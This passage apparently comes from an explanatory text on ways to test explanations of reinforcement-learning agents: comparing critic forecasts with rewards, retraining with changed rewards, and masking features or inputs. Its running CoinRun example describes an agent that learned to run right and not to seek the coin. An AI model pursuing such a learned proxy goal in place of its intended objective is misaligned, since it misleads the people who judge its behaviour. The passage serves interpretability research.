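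**Comparing forecasts with collected rewards** reveals a critic's errors only on some levels. On the training levels, the CoinRun critic could predict 9 and the agent could collect 9, so the comparison would show no error. The comparison also has to use rewards the agent actually collected. *xSRL* (2024), a system that explains an agent's estimates of risk and task reward, measures how closely its explanations match those estimates, so an explanation that exactly copied a wrong estimate would get a perfect score.

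**Changing a reward part and retraining** shows what caused the agent to learn its behaviour. The CoinRun agent would have had no reward to learn from if the coin had been worth nothing, so the coin reward is a cause of its running right, even though the trained agent isn't running to the coin. MacGlashan and colleagues' test with the penalty for falling is more useful, because the robot's early behaviour changed as their explanation predicted.

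**Changing internal features** is the only one of the four that examines the policy at the moment of choice. It also takes the most work, and an easier version is to change the input. Cheng and colleagues describe a test in which researchers remove everything an explanation marks as unimportant and check that the agent performs almost as well as before. For the CoinRun agent, an engineer could erase the coin from the picture on a training level. If the agent still ran to the end, the explanation "it runs right to get the coin" would be doubtful, even without a test on levels where the coin had been moved.

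Lu and colleagues nearly combined such a test with reward decomposition when they gave their agent only the masked features. Whenever the agent's preferred action changed, something outside the explanation had affected its original choice.

Identifying features inside a network doesn't replace the three methods. Baier and colleagues point out that knowing which features influenced an action doesn't show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective. In Sokoban, a channel can show that the agent plans to push a box left, but a person needs to know the game's rules to see what the push achieves.
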